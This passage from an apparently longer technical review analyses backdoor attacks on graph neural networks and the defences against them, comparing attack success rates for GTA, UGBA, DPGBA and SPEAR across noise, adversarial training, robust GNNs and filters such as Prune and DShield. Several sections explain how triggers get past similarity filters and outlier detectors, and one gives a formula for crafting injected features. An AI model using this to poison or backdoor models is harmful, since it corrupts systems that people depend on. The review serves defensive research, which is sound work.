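| Pubmed | 85.2% | 3.80 points |

The attack therefore still succeeded about 80% of the time. Zheng and colleagues report an average fall of 8.26 points. If that average covers all five of their datasets, the falls on the other two must have averaged about 12 points.

They offer two explanations: random changes cannot precisely destroy the feature values that the attack chose, and they have no effect on the trigger's structure. The test cannot distinguish between the two, but another of their experiments suggests that the exact features mattered little to VGAE, so noise could do little to weaken the attack by changing them. In a cruder version of the attack, the injected nodes copy features from existing nodes at random, and the same number of edges is added at random. With VGAE, this version still reached an ASR of 74% to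 76% on the three datasets, so optimising the edges and features together added only 9 to 14 points. The exact features or the exact edges mattered more with GIC, a link predictor that also uses clusters of nodes, where the crude version reached 35% on Cora and the optimised one 99%.

The test favoured the defender because it added noise only to the injected nodes. A defender who knew which nodes those were would simply delete them. However, the noise level of 10% was low, which favoured the attacker. Zheng and colleagues also don't specify how they modified a feature, and flipping a 0 to a 1 is a much bigger change than slightly adjusting a decimal.

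The main results also don't report how often a clean model predicts a link between the target nodes when the trigger is present. It might predict some of these links, because two nodes that share neighbours are more likely to be linked in most real networks, and the trigger can give the target nodes two shared neighbours. The test dates from 2022 and covers one attack, one model and one mild form of noise. The reason to expect similar results elsewhere is the arithmetic of message passing.

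### What noise does to message passing

In Pan and Chen's decomposition, introduced earlier, an attack shifts a node's representation by one sum for the changed connections and another for the changed features. Now suppose a defender adds noise $\varepsilon_u$ to the features of every node, independently and with an average of zero. The shift in the representation becomes

$$\sum_u \left(\pi'_{vu}-\pi_{vu}\right)x_u \;+\; \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\,\Delta x_u \;+\; \sum_u \pi'_{vu}\,\varepsilon_u .$$

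The first two sums are unchanged, and the third is zero on average. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ in each feature, the third sum has standard deviation $s\sqrt{\sum_u \pi'^2_{vu}}$. For a plain average over $n$ nodes this is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so combining neighbours cancels much of the noise before it reaches the classifier.

A second result of Pan and Chen's concerns the direction of the shift. Let $w_c$ be the weights with which the last layer scores class $c$, and $\bar{w}_v$ the average of these weights over all classes, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them for node $v$. A small shift $\Delta h_v$ makes the target class $y_t$ more likely only if

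$$\left\langle w_{y_t}-\bar{w}_v,\; \Delta h_v\right\rangle > 0 .$$

The trigger has to push the representation towards the target class. Adding zero-mean noise does not change the average inner product between this push and the target-class direction, so a trigger that pushed towards the target class without noise still does so on average.

Suppose a model averages the values of a node and its neighbours and uses the sign of the average as the node's label. A node and its two neighbours all have the value −1, so the correct label is negative. A trigger then connects the node to four others with the value +1. The average of the seven values becomes $(4-3)/7 \approx +0.14$, so the model wrongly labels the node positive.

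Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each value gives the average a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.076. The average lies almost two standard deviations above zero, so the sign is still wrong about 97% of the time. If edge dropping instead removes each of the six edges with probability one half, the sign is wrong whenever the surviving trigger nodes outnumber the node and its other surviving neighbours.

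| Treatment | Wrong label | Tie | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| Noise, standard deviation 1 | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Each edge dropped with probability ½ | 34% | 31% | 34% |

The strengths of the two changes are not comparable, because deleting half the edges is much more drastic than the milder noise. But no amount of this noise can bring the error below 50%, since the average stays positive. A majority vote over many noisy copies would increase the error, because it would choose the wrong label almost every time. Dropping edges changes the weights $\pi'$ themselves, and it is harmless to the same node without a trigger, because both of its neighbours have the value −1.

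Zero-mean noise does not remove a feature trigger either. Suppose the attacker leaves the edges unchanged and overwrites the node's own value with +3. The average of the three values is then +0.33, and its sign stays wrong more than 99% of the time under noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

The illustration makes two simplifications that could matter in practice. It leaves out the non-linear functions in real GNNs, which can turn zero-mean noise in the input into a systematic change in the output. It also assumes that noise averages zero, which some kinds do not. For example, setting a random 40% of feature values to zero multiplies every feature by 0.6 on average. In the illustration, that shrinks the average from +0.14 to +0.09, because the trigger's contribution and the honest one shrink in the same proportion.

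### How much edges or features can carry alone

If triggers needed both edges and features to work, destroying the features would be enough to disable them. The best evidence on this comes from *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares four attacks on graph classification: GTA, GTA-t, SBA and the paper's own attack, ABARC. GTA-t is a restricted version of GTA that optimises only the trigger's edges. SBA also changes only edges, while the graph-level version of ABARC changes only features.

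They ran each attack on three GNN designs, with and without a defence that randomly removes 40% of a graph's nodes and sets 40% of the remaining nodes' features to zero. The defence repeats this and takes a majority vote of the predictions. Each cell below gives the range of the attack success rate (ASR) over the three designs, first without the defence and then with it.

| Attack | Trigger changes | AIDS | PROTEINS | Fingerprint |
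|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | edges and features | 99%, then 79–87% | 98–100%, then 71–89% | 98–100%, then 83–88% |
| GTA-t | edges | 48–62%, then 41–49% | 77–82%, then 45–69% | 82–84%, then 71–81% |
| SBA | edges | 98–100%, then 75–78% | 98%, then 61–77% | 94–96%, then 66–70% |
| ABARC | features | 97–99%, then 94–95% | 96–100%, then 96–98% | 99–100%, then 94–96% |

Dong and colleagues conclude from GTA-t that a trigger's topology is not enough by itself. The SBA results in the same table contradict this, because a fixed subgraph reached at least 94% everywhere without changing the features. GTA-t may have failed because it tailors its edges to each graph, which gives the model a less consistent pattern to learn. Its training may also have gone badly, since it reduced clean accuracy on AIDS by 10 to 26 percentage points.

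The rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Dong and colleagues put triggers into a quarter of the test graphs but do not state whether any of these already belonged to the target class. In PROTEINS, 60% of all graphs do, so an ASR of 77% would be much less impressive if the triggered graphs were chosen at random. The samples are also small. A quarter of the PROTEINS test set is 56 graphs, so a single graph changes the ASR by 1.8 percentage points.

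Zheng and colleagues also attacked DeepWalk and node2vec, two older methods that learn from random walks along the edges and never use node features, so only the trigger's edges could have had an effect. The ASR was between 43% and 53% on three citation graphs, compared with an average of 83% for GNNs across all their datasets. Part of the attack's success came from general damage to the models. On Cora, poisoning reduced how often DeepWalk ranked a real link above a false one from 87% to 63%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

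Triggers that change only node features can be at least as effective as structural ones. The ABARC attack picks a random 20% of a graph's nodes and, for each feature, gives them all the same value. This value is the graph's average for that feature plus an offset. It must stay within the range found in the graph and be a whole number where the feature requires one, such as an atomic number. The graph's features must also remain similar enough to the originals. The attacker had access to only 1% of the data.

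The random defence barely affected ABARC because the trigger is repeated across several nodes. An average PROTEINS graph has 39 nodes, eight of which carry the trigger. After the defence removes 40% of the nodes, about five of the eight remain, each with about 60% of its altered features. SBA depends on edges, and its ASR fell by 21 to 38 points. An edge survives only if both its nodes do, which happens about 36% of the time. The defence removed both nodes and features, but the drop probably came from the missing nodes, since SBA's trigger contained no altered features.

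In node classification, the target node's neighbours can weaken a feature trigger through message passing. Dong and colleagues tested an earlier attack that changes only the features an explanation method marks as important. Its attack success rate was between 74% and 84% on Cora but only 40% to 52% on CiteSeer, and they attribute its weakness to its neglect of message passing. Their own node-level attack also cuts edges between the target and dissimilar neighbours, so its success rate of 96% or more doesn't isolate the effect of features. Using features alone, SPEAR reached 93% to 100% on four graphs in Pan and Chen's tests.

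### When feature noise could help

Feature noise is most likely to work against a trigger that depends on small differences or on an exact combination of values. In Pan and Chen's tests, SPEAR altered five of the 128 features of a node in OGB-arxiv. If a defender set each feature to zero with probability 0.4, a backdoor that responds only to all five together would work in only 8% of attempts. A backdoor that adds up their separate effects would usually still have at least three of the five, which may be enough. Only an experiment can show which kind of backdoor a given GNN has learned.

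Noise on the scale of ordinary features would hardly change the very large feature values that UGBA can produce, but it would disturb DPGBA's ordinary-looking values more. Even then, the triggered node's other neighbours dilute the noise as well as the trigger.

Dong and colleagues' results for the earlier node-level attack suggest what to expect against a weak feature trigger. For node classification, their defence prunes edges at random and again zeroes 40% of the features. It lowered the ASR by 4 to 11 points with GCN and with GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, but the ASR rose by about four points with GraphSAGE on both citation graphs.

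A defender can also add the noise during training, so that the model stops relying on tiny differences between features. However, the poisoned examples receive noise as well, so the model may learn to recognise a noisy trigger. Adversarial training has the same problem. It replaces random noise with the noise that most increases the model's error.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was developed against attacks that alter a model's input at prediction time. It trains the model on the most harmful alterations within a set limit:

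$$\min_\theta \;\sum_i \;\max_{(A',X')\,\in\,\mathcal{B}(A,X)} \;\ell\big(f_\theta(A',X')_i,\; y_i\big).$$

$\mathcal{B}(A,X)$ is the set of graphs that differ from the training graph by no more than the limit. Training alternates between two steps. The inner maximisation searches this set for the graph on which the model performs worst. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model predicts the training labels on that graph too.

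The changes a model learns to resist depend on what the inner step may alter. In the feature version, $A'$ stays equal to $A$ and each node's features may move by at most a distance $\epsilon$. The search is easy because it can follow the gradient in small steps. But the weights $\pi$ in Pan and Chen's formula never change, so training does not prepare the model for the first sum, through which new connections act.

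In the edge version, the inner step can add or delete a limited number of edges. An edge is either present or absent, so the search has to treat each entry of the adjacency matrix as a fraction between 0 and 1 and round it afterwards. OGB-arxiv has about 14 billion pairs of nodes, so a practical search can only consider some of them at a time. This version trains the model on changed connections, but it cannot imitate most backdoor attacks unless the inner step can also inject nodes and choose their features.

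The training labels cause a deeper problem. For a poisoned node $\tilde{v}_j$, the label in the data is the target class $y_t$, and its term in the sum is

$$\max\; \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_j + \text{perturbation}),\; y_t\big).$$

For a poisoned node labelled $y_t$, the inner step of adversarial training looks for a change that stops the model from predicting $y_t$, and the outer step trains the model to predict $y_t$ anyway. This strengthens the link between the trigger and the target class and makes it harder to disrupt. A model can be very stable under small changes and still have learned a false rule from its data. Robustness to small changes is also weak evidence of robustness to large ones, and a trigger of three new nodes may be well over the size limit used in training.

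Adversarial training might still remove the backdoor. The trigger is an extremely effective way to cause errors in a backdoored model, so the inner step might rediscover it if the perturbation limit is wide enough to include it. The inner step would then attach something like the trigger to correctly labelled clean nodes, and the outer step would train the model to ignore it. Clean nodes usually far outnumber poisoned ones, so these counterexamples could outweigh the poisoned examples. However, training against such large changes is likely to reduce clean accuracy.

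Few measurements exist that would settle this. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, list adversarial training among the existing defences against altered edges and injected nodes, and write that most existing methods remain vulnerable to backdoors. But they base that claim on earlier papers, and neither they nor Pan and Chen include an adversarially trained GNN in their backdoor comparisons.

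### Robust GNNs under backdoor attacks

Both groups tested other GNNs designed to withstand tampering. The table gives the range of ASR across Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

| Model | Tested by | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | Pan and Chen | 93–100% | 99–100% | 97–100% | 93–100% |
| RobustGCN | Pan and Chen | 87–100% | 88–95% | 97–100% | 91–100% |
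| Randomized smoothing | Pan and Chen | 39–53% | 27–51% | 47–97% | 83–97% |
| GCN, no defence | Feng and colleagues | 96–100% | 93–100% | 90–100% | not tested |
| DP-MoE | Feng and colleagues | 31–77% | 84–99% | 90–100% | not tested |
| SoftMedian | Feng and colleagues | 23–41% | 14–53% | 22–99% | not tested |

The two sets of tests are not directly comparable. On OGB-arxiv, for instance, Pan and Chen poisoned 565 nodes, whereas Feng and colleagues let the attacker poison 3% of the graph, or about 5,000 nodes.

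RobustGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less influence to nodes with wide distributions. The width is meant to absorb the effects of tampering, but RobustGCN did almost nothing against backdoors. DP-MoE is the closest of these models to feature noise because it adds adaptive noise to counteract features that injected nodes have affected. It reduced GTA's success, with large differences between repeated runs, but had little effect on UGBA and DPGBA.

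RobustGCN and DP-MoE do work against the attacks they were designed for. In another test by Feng and colleagues, an attacker injected 1,000 nodes into OGB-arxiv only to lower accuracy. An ordinary GCN fell from 62.3% to 58.8%, while RobustGCN kept 61.2% and DP-MoE 61.8%. UGBA and DPGBA also inject nodes, but in those attacks the model has learned from false labels to associate the nodes with the attacker's target class, and dampening unusual signals doesn't undo that association.

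The more successful models change how the GNN uses its connections. The version of randomized smoothing that Pan and Chen cite was designed for changes to a graph's structure, and it cut the ASR of GTA and UGBA by roughly half or more. SPEAR's ASR stayed at 83% or more, as expected, because its trigger has no edges to disrupt. Smoothing also lowered clean accuracy, by about seven points on Cora under GTA.

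SoftMedian still compares features, but it does so to weight neighbours: it calculates the median of each feature among a node's neighbours and gives less weight to those far from it. This works while the trigger nodes are a minority. In the earlier illustration, four of the seven values are +1, so the median is +1 and the method would favour the trigger. Its results on Flickr are also doubtful. Its clean accuracy there was 40.32% under all three attacks, with no variation between runs. Dong and colleagues report that about 42% of Flickr labels belong to a single class, so a model that always guessed this class would do about as well.

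(GNNGuard, which reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes, gave very uneven results in both sets of tests.)

### A mixture of experts

Feng and colleagues based their own defence, RGMoE, on the observation that GNNs trained together do not all learn the same backdoor. A *mixture of experts* contains many small models, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each input and combines their answers. Feng and colleagues trained an ordinary mixture of 48 GNN experts on OGB-arxiv with UGBA's poison. About a fifth of the experts had an ASR below 20%, but the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked inputs to an expert that could resist the attack.

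RGMoE tries to increase the number of resistant experts and to make the router choose them.

1. For each expert, it estimates how much information each neighbour contributes to a node's new representation. The estimates for node $v$ form a vector $I_v^k$, which describes the neighbours that expert $k$ relies on.
2. During training, a penalty pushes the experts to rely on different neighbours. For each node and each pair of selected experts $i$ and $j$, the penalty is $\max\big(0,\, \cos(I_v^i, I_v^j) - m\big)$, where $m$ is the amount of similarity allowed without charge.
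3. After this training, it measures how far the experts disagree about each node. Nodes whose disagreement is more than one standard deviation above the average count as suspicious.
4. It trains the router again. For suspicious nodes, the training label is now the average of all the experts' predictions, optionally with less weight on the class the mixture first predicted. This makes the router less inclined to follow the majority. The other labelled nodes keep their original labels.

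The disagreement in step 3 can be used to detect attacks without knowing what the trigger looks like. If some experts use the trigger node and others ignore it, their predictions will differ on an attacked node and agree on most clean ones.

The results were much better than those of the other robust models. Across three attacks and four graphs, the highest ASR was 3.2%, for GTA on OGB-arxiv, and most were below 2%. Clean accuracy was usually close to that of an ordinary GCN, although the figures are a little uncertain. For GTA on Cora, the main results report 89.7% and the appendix reports 85.7% for what appears to be the same experiment.

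Both parts of the method seem necessary, but which one matters more varies. On OGB-arxiv under DPGBA, the ASR was 91% without the penalty for similar experts and 2% when the router picked experts at random. Under GTA on the same graph, it was 18% without the penalty and 79% with random routing. The number of experts also matters. With 12 experts, the ASR under DPGBA was above 25% on three of the four graphs, and it approached zero only with 48. A defender has to train all 48, although the model runs only eight for each prediction.

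Feng and colleagues tested only triggers made of added nodes, which leaves out the case that would be hardest for the method, a trigger in the features of the node being classified. The penalty makes the experts rely on different neighbours, but they all still use that node's features. A trigger there, like SPEAR's, could influence every expert at once, which might leave no disagreement for the method to detect. Also, none of the three attacks was designed against RGMoE. An attacker who knew about it could train a trigger to fool as many experts as possible.

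## Filtering by similarity, outlier score and label-free comparison

Filtering is meant to find the trigger and delete it, usually before training, whereas robust GNNs leave it in the graph and are designed to limit its influence. Filtering needs a measurable property that separates trigger nodes from ordinary ones, and attackers have repeatedly responded by designing triggers without that property.

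### Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes

Dai and colleagues proposed a filter called Prune in the same paper as their attack, UGBA. It relies on homophily and scores every edge by the cosine similarity of its two nodes' features,

$$s(u,v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\|x_u\|\,\|x_v\|},$$

and deletes the edges with the lowest scores, in their test the lowest 10%. A stricter version, Prune+LD, also discards the training labels of the nodes on those edges, because a poisoned node that has lost its trigger still carries a false label.

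They tested both on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers, against GTA and two variants of SBA.

| Defence | ASR, SBA-Samp | ASR, SBA-Gen | ASR, GTA | Accuracy, graph without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 65.5% |
| Prune | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% | 62.2% |
| Prune+LD | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% | 62.6% |

The filters reduce clean accuracy on the poisoned graphs by only about one point, but they are imprecise. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* found that Prune caught every GTA trigger in the Cora training graph, but fewer than 1% of the nodes it flagged were triggers.

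UGBA gets past Prune because it keeps the similarity across every trigger edge at or above a threshold $T$. If $T$ is higher than the defender's threshold, Prune keeps all the trigger edges. Raising the defender's threshold above $T$ would also delete many clean edges. *E-SAGE* (2024) reports that Prune cut GTA's ASR from 95% to 7% on Cora and from 90% to 4% on PubMed, but cut UGBA's only from 80% to 76% on Cora and from 93.2% to 92.9% on PubMed.

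### Reweighting edges, and what the scores leave out

GNNGuard, which Xiang Zhang and Marinka Zitnik published in 2020 as a defence against tampered graphs in general, uses similarity more gradually. It adjusts the weights of edges during training, so that a node takes less from neighbours that do not resemble it. A simplified rule of this kind would be

$$w_{vu} = \frac{\max(s(v,u),\,0)}{\sum_{t\in N(v)} \max(s(v,t),\,0)}.$$

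Suppose a target node in OGB-arxiv has two clean neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.83, the average that Pan and Chen measured for clean nodes. At their averages for trigger nodes, a GTA node (−0.10) would get no weight, a DPGBA node (0.09) about 5% and a UGBA node (0.80) 33%, almost the same as each clean neighbour.

The tests in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* mostly fit this pattern. With GNNGuard, GTA's attack success rate (ASR) was 12% or less on five of six graphs, while UGBA's still reached 100% on Cora and 95% on Flickr. On PubMed, however, GNNGuard cut UGBA's ASR to 5%, so UGBA's trigger does not always resemble its target closely enough to evade the filter.

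Prune and GNNGuard both act on edges, so they can disable a structural trigger. But Prune keeps or removes an edge based only on a comparison of its two nodes' features, and GNNGuard starts from the same comparison. If an attacker rewired existing nodes that already resemble each other, Prune would keep all the new edges.

Prune can make a feature trigger more effective. The altered node no longer resembles its clean neighbours, so Prune cuts the edges to them and removes their diluting effect on the trigger. Yu, Ma and colleagues, in *DShield* (2025), tested Prune against EBA, an attack that rewrites some of a node's features. Prune raised the ASR from 72% to 100% on Cora and from 57% to 100% on Flickr, but lowered it from 81% to 65% on OGB-arxiv. They likewise suggest that removing normal nodes or edges amplifies the influence of the poisoned ones.

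### Deleting nodes that an autoencoder reconstructs badly

Zhang and Dai's outlier detection scores nodes instead of edges. A graph autoencoder compresses each node's features and connections into a short code and then tries to rebuild them from the code. Most of the graph is ordinary, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild ordinary nodes well, and the filter deletes the nodes with the largest errors. A version of the score that uses only features is

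$$r(v) = \big\|x_v - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(x_v))\big\|_1 .$$

The outlier score can expose the very large feature values in UGBA's triggers, which Prune misses. DPGBA's generator learns to evade this kind of outlier detector.

*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two filters on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The table averages ASR over three GNN designs and gives the range across the four graphs.

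| Attack | No defence | Prune | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 89–94% | 0–28% | below 0.1% |
| UGBA | 89–98% | 90–99% | below 0.1% |
| UGBA, clean-label version | 79–100% | 81–98% | 0–6% |
| DPGBA | 92–98% | 87–90% | 92–95% |

The results are less settled than the table suggests. DPGBA's trigger nodes do not have to resemble their targets, so Prune should catch many of them. It did in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, where it cut DPGBA's ASR to between 4% and 20% on four of six graphs, including Cora and OGB-arxiv.

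The results of the same two papers differ even more for outlier detection. For UGBA on Cora, Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 0.03%, while *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* reports 100%. In the second paper, the filter removed every trigger node attached to a training target, but it ran only before training, so triggers added later still reached the model.

The paper argues that such a trigger can fool even a cleanly trained GNN. In a single layer without the non-linear function, an injected node $w$ adds $x_w/\sqrt{d_w d_v}$ to the representation of its target $v$. Write $h'_v$ for the rest of that representation and $h^*$ for the representation of any node that the model correctly puts in the target class. An attacker who sets

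$$x_w = \sqrt{d_w d_v}\,\left(h^* - h'_v\right)$$

makes the two nodes indistinguishable to the model. The required features grow with the number of the target's neighbours, so they may well be conspicuous.

This probably doesn't account for the full 100%. Yu and colleagues trained a GNN on the clean graph, then attached triggers from an adapted version of UGBA to Cora nodes, and the GNN assigned only 8% of those nodes to the target class. The generators in the two tests may have produced features of very different sizes.

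### Trigger nodes that resemble each other

UGBA compares a trigger node with its target and DPGBA compares it with the whole graph, but neither compares it with other trigger nodes. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* made that comparison and found that the generators, which are supposed to tailor each trigger to its target, mostly produce similar triggers. On Cora, nearly all the trigger nodes from GTA and DPGBA had collapsed to one feature vector. UGBA's varied more, because they have to resemble different targets, but they were still much more alike than clean nodes are. The trigger nodes also tended to have the same number of edges.

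A likely reason is that a GNN learns a uniform pattern most easily, and the attack rewards the generator for whatever the GNN learns. The paper's defence, SimGuard, uses the repetition in three steps:

1. It clusters nodes with nearly identical features. A cluster counts as a set of triggers if its nodes also have nearly identical degrees (a variance below 0.001). This second condition protects honest papers in OGB-arxiv whose features happen to be close.
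2. UGBA's triggers vary too much to form such clusters. SimGuard therefore picks a sample of $m$ nodes $y_i$ that an autoencoder reconstructs well, and gives every node $x$ the score
$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\|x-y_i\|_1}{\|x\|_1+\|y_i\|_1}.$$
It sorts the scores and flags everything above the largest gap, which avoids a fixed threshold.
3. It trains a small detector to separate the flagged nodes from the clean sample, and uses this detector on new inputs at prediction time.

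In tests of four attacks on six graphs, SimGuard found every trigger in the training graphs, and at least 93% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. The attack success rate (ASR) fell below 10% in every case except DPGBA on Flickr, where it was 86%. In that case, 99.8% of the attacked nodes still went back to the label they had before the attack, so the clean model had evidently put most of them in the target class already.

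The paper calls that share the *defence recovery rate*. It is stricter than the ASR, because a defence can lower the ASR by moving nodes into any other class, even a wrong one. The paper's printed formula differs slightly from its verbal definition, and its results only make sense with the verbal one. SimGuard is restricted to triggers that consist of added nodes, so it offers no protection against a feature trigger.

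### Tests of structure alone

TCF, from *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Defense*, ignores features when it searches for triggers. It begins by screening all nodes with three inexpensive tests:

- *Local spectral moments* summarise the closed walks around a node. For instance, the entry $(A^3)_{vv}$ is twice the number of triangles that contain $v$.
- *Node-colour rarity* comes from a standard procedure for comparing graphs, which gives two nodes the same colour only if their immediate surroundings match. A rare colour is suspicious.
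- *Local density* is how densely the network around a node is connected, measured in standard deviations from the average.

TCF merges the three results into one p-value per node and limits how many clean nodes it wrongly flags. A second detector then separates ordinary neighbourhoods from compact artificial triggers, which TCF generates from two standard random-graph models. Finally, TCF deletes a suspicious subgraph only if doing so changes the model's prediction for the node. The paper reports that ASR typically fell below 5% for three attacks on Cora, PubMed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, while clean accuracy was maintained.

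TCF is the most direct answer so far to the problem with Prune and GNNGuard. It tests connections, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising the features of injected nodes. However, the attacker can disguise the connections instead. SimGuard's measurements on PubMed show that the nodes that GTA and UGBA used to attach their triggers all had exactly one edge. If that count includes the edge to the target, the effective trigger is a single node attached to the target, and structural screening has little to distinguish it from the many benign nodes in a citation graph that also have one edge. The second stage also relies on artificial triggers, which may not resemble real ones.

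The final check could fail against clean-label poisoning, where the poisoned training nodes already belong to the target class. The model will often predict that class with or without the trigger, so TCF would leave the trigger in place. TCF could still catch the trigger later, when the attacker attaches it to a node from another class.

### Three signals at once

MAD, the method of Zhao and colleagues, deletes anything that looks abnormal on at least one of three measures. The first is the standard deviation of a node's own feature values, which a neural trigger generator tends to make unusually large. The second is the distance $\|h_u-h_v\|_2$ between the representations of two linked nodes in a trained GCN. The third is the entropy of the class probabilities $p_c$ that another trained GNN gives a node,

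$$H(v) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c ,$$

which is close to zero if the GNN is nearly certain of one class. Trigger nodes and their targets often have a very low entropy because the attack trains the model to be certain about them.

The thresholds are fixed to select the most extreme 3% on each measure for Cora and PubMed, and the most extreme 1% for the two larger graphs. On Cora, feature spread and entropy each select about 65 training nodes, although the attacker poisoned only ten, using three-node triggers. Clean accuracy still never fell by more than 1.5 points. The highest ASR over the four attacks in the table above was 3.8%, and against DPGBA it was below 1%.

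Each of the three measures alone removed most of DPGBA's effect. The least effective, the distance between representations, left an ASR of about 15% on OGB-arxiv. DPGBA's triggers therefore pass an autoencoder but fail a check as simple as a standard deviation. A generator could probably learn to pass that check too, and none of the attacks tested was designed to evade MAD. The thresholds are also a weakness, because Zhao and colleagues advise tuning them for each dataset, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure the ASR to guide the tuning.

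### Comparison with a model trained without labels

The filters described so far look for unusual nodes or edges. DShield, by Yu and colleagues, looks for training nodes whose labels or decisive features don't fit. The defender has a poisoned graph from a third party, but no clean validation data and no information about the trigger or target class. The attacks fall into two groups.

In a *dirty-label* attack, the poisoned nodes have false labels. A GNN trained on these labels places the poisoned nodes close to the genuine members of the target class, whereas a GNN trained without labels leaves the two groups far apart. Yu and colleagues call this mismatch *semantic drift*.

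A defence cannot detect a clean-label attack by looking for false labels, because there are none. In GCBA and PerCBA, the two clean-label attacks that Yu and colleagues study, the attacker alters the features of nodes that already belong to the target class. The trained model then relies heavily on the altered features, and the poisoned nodes all have similar important features. Yu and colleagues call this *attribute over-emphasis*.

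DShield combines the two signals as follows.

1. It trains an ordinary GNN on the poisoned graph, backdoor included.
2. It trains a second GNN without labels. This step makes two altered copies of the graph by dropping edges and masking features, preferably unimportant ones. The GNN learns to give a node similar representations in both copies and different nodes different representations. It must also be able to rebuild the original features.
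3. For every label $y$, it computes the squared distances between all nodes with that label, once in the label-free model and once in the ordinary one. It keeps the positive part of the difference,
$$D_s^y = \max\left(D_{\text{free}}^y - D_{\text{ordinary}}^y,\; 0\right).$$
4. It uses gradients to find the features that contribute to each node's label in the ordinary model, compresses them to a few dimensions with a method called UMAP, and computes a second matrix of distances, $D_a^y$.
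5. It adds the two matrices, weighting each by its standard deviation, and clusters the nodes. The largest cluster counts as clean and everything outside it as suspicious.
6. Every class has some unusual members, so step 5 flags honest nodes as well. DShield therefore scores each label by how far its suspicious nodes lie from its clean ones. It treats only labels with outlying scores as target classes and returns the suspicious nodes of all other labels to the clean set.
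7. It trains the final model to minimise
$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} - \gamma \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}.$$
The second term rewards the model for getting the planted labels wrong on the poisoned nodes.

Yu and colleagues compared DShield with six other defences. They poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in PubMed, 80 in Flickr and 160 in OGB-arxiv. The table shows the ASR with a GCN for two structural attacks and three that alter features.

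| Attack | Type | Cora: none, Prune, DShield | PubMed: none, Prune, DShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | structural, dirty-label | 96%, 16%, 1% | 97%, 46%, 1% |
| UGBA | structural, dirty-label | 98%, 54%, 1% | 93%, 67%, 2% |
| EBA | feature, dirty-label | 72%, 100%, 3% | 85%, 100%, 3% |
| GCBA | feature, clean-label | 82%, 100%, 1% | 79%, 100%, 2% |
| PerCBA | feature, clean-label | 85%, 69%, 3% | 100%, 96%, 8% |

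DShield also cut DPGBA's ASR from 96% to 3% on Cora. It is the only filter here that the tests show working against triggers in the edges and triggers in the features. Both signals seem to be needed. Without the requirement to rebuild features in step 2, UGBA's ASR on Cora was 64% but GCBA's stayed below 1%. Without UMAP, GCBA's was 75% and UGBA's stayed below 1%. (The results for UGBA on Cora without the rebuilding and with random instead of selective dropping are identical to the last digit, including the variation between runs, so one of them may be a copying error.)

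Clean accuracy usually fell by one to three points on Cora, but by six under DPGBA. It sometimes rose on OGB-arxiv. The method takes about 20 minutes on OGB-arxiv, or three minutes with a faster software library, while Prune takes under four seconds.

**Where it fails.** In the standard tests with a GCN, the defence left the highest ASRs for three attacks on PubMed and one on OGB-arxiv. On PubMed, the ASR fell only from 48% to 46% for TRAP, from 50% to 41% for TLN, and from 63% to 36% for SBA. TLN gives its trigger nodes features typical of the target class. On OGB-arxiv, the ASR fell from 83% to 36% for GB-FGSM, which uses a single-node trigger. With a GAT, GTA still had an ASR of 32% on OGB-arxiv.

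The ASR that remained for TRAP, TLN and SBA on PubMed may be mostly ordinary classification error. When Yu and colleagues trained a GNN on a clean graph and then attached triggers from several other attacks to PubMed nodes, the GNN still usually assigned about 38% to 40% of those nodes to the target class.

The best results on PubMed, an ASR of 1% or 2%, are oddly low by the same baseline, since a model without a backdoor would probably show a much higher ASR. The likely cause is the second term in step 7, which trains the model to avoid the target class when the input contains something like the trigger. That stops the attacker but does not necessarily restore the node's correct label, and Yu and colleagues do not report how often it does.

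DShield assumes that a clean cluster contains more than half of the nodes with a given label. The robustness tests on Cora stayed well within this limit, with at most 30 poisoned nodes and an average of about 77 labelled nodes per class. But an attacker can choose the target class. If a class in OGB-arxiv had fewer than 160 clean labelled nodes, the 160 poisoned nodes of the standard test would outnumber them, and DShield might keep the poisoned nodes and discard the clean ones.

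The clean-label tests also don't cover structural triggers. They use GCBA and PerCBA, which both alter the poisoned node's own features, and step 4 examines those features. In a clean-label attack that adds nodes, such as the version of UGBA that Zhao and colleagues used, the label is correct and the poisoned node's own features are unchanged. The added nodes may still shift the poisoned node's representation enough for step 3 to detect, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

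An adaptation of DShield to graph classification cut the attack success rate of a subgraph trigger on PROTEINS from 100% to zero. Tests on two other datasets are less informative because the models there classified only 23% to 41% of clean graphs correctly.

### What it costs an attacker to evade a filter

Each new filter is supposed to make attacks harder, even if attackers can evade it. A trigger must be distinctive enough for the GNN to learn, and every property the attacker has to disguise limits how distinctive it can be. If this argument holds, attacks that disguise more properties should succeed less often on undefended models.

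The published sequence of attacks doesn't show this. UGBA satisfies a constraint that GTA ignores and is at least as successful in most tests. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because UGBA also chooses better nodes to poison. Similarly, DPGBA has extra components to compensate for its less conspicuous features.

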